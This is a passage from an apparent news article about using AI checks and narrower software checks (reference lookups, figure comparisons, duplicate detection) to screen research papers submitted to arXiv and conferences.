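A more ordinary method would be to run a similar AI check before submitting and revise the paper until it passes. That would improve some papers, but others would just describe the same faulty experiment more convincingly. In Arbuzov and colleagues' main simulation, the AI check makes random errors, so the simulation doesn't account for authors who learn how to pass it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's tools don't stay useful for long, partly because users react to them.

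Software is easier to trust with narrow checks, such as looking up each reference, comparing the figures in an abstract with those in the tables, and searching for duplicated results. These checks might have caught the mismatched figures in Zhu's paper on simulated doctors and the identical tables the Reddit reader reported. They would also work at workshops, which the conferences' caps don't seem to cover.
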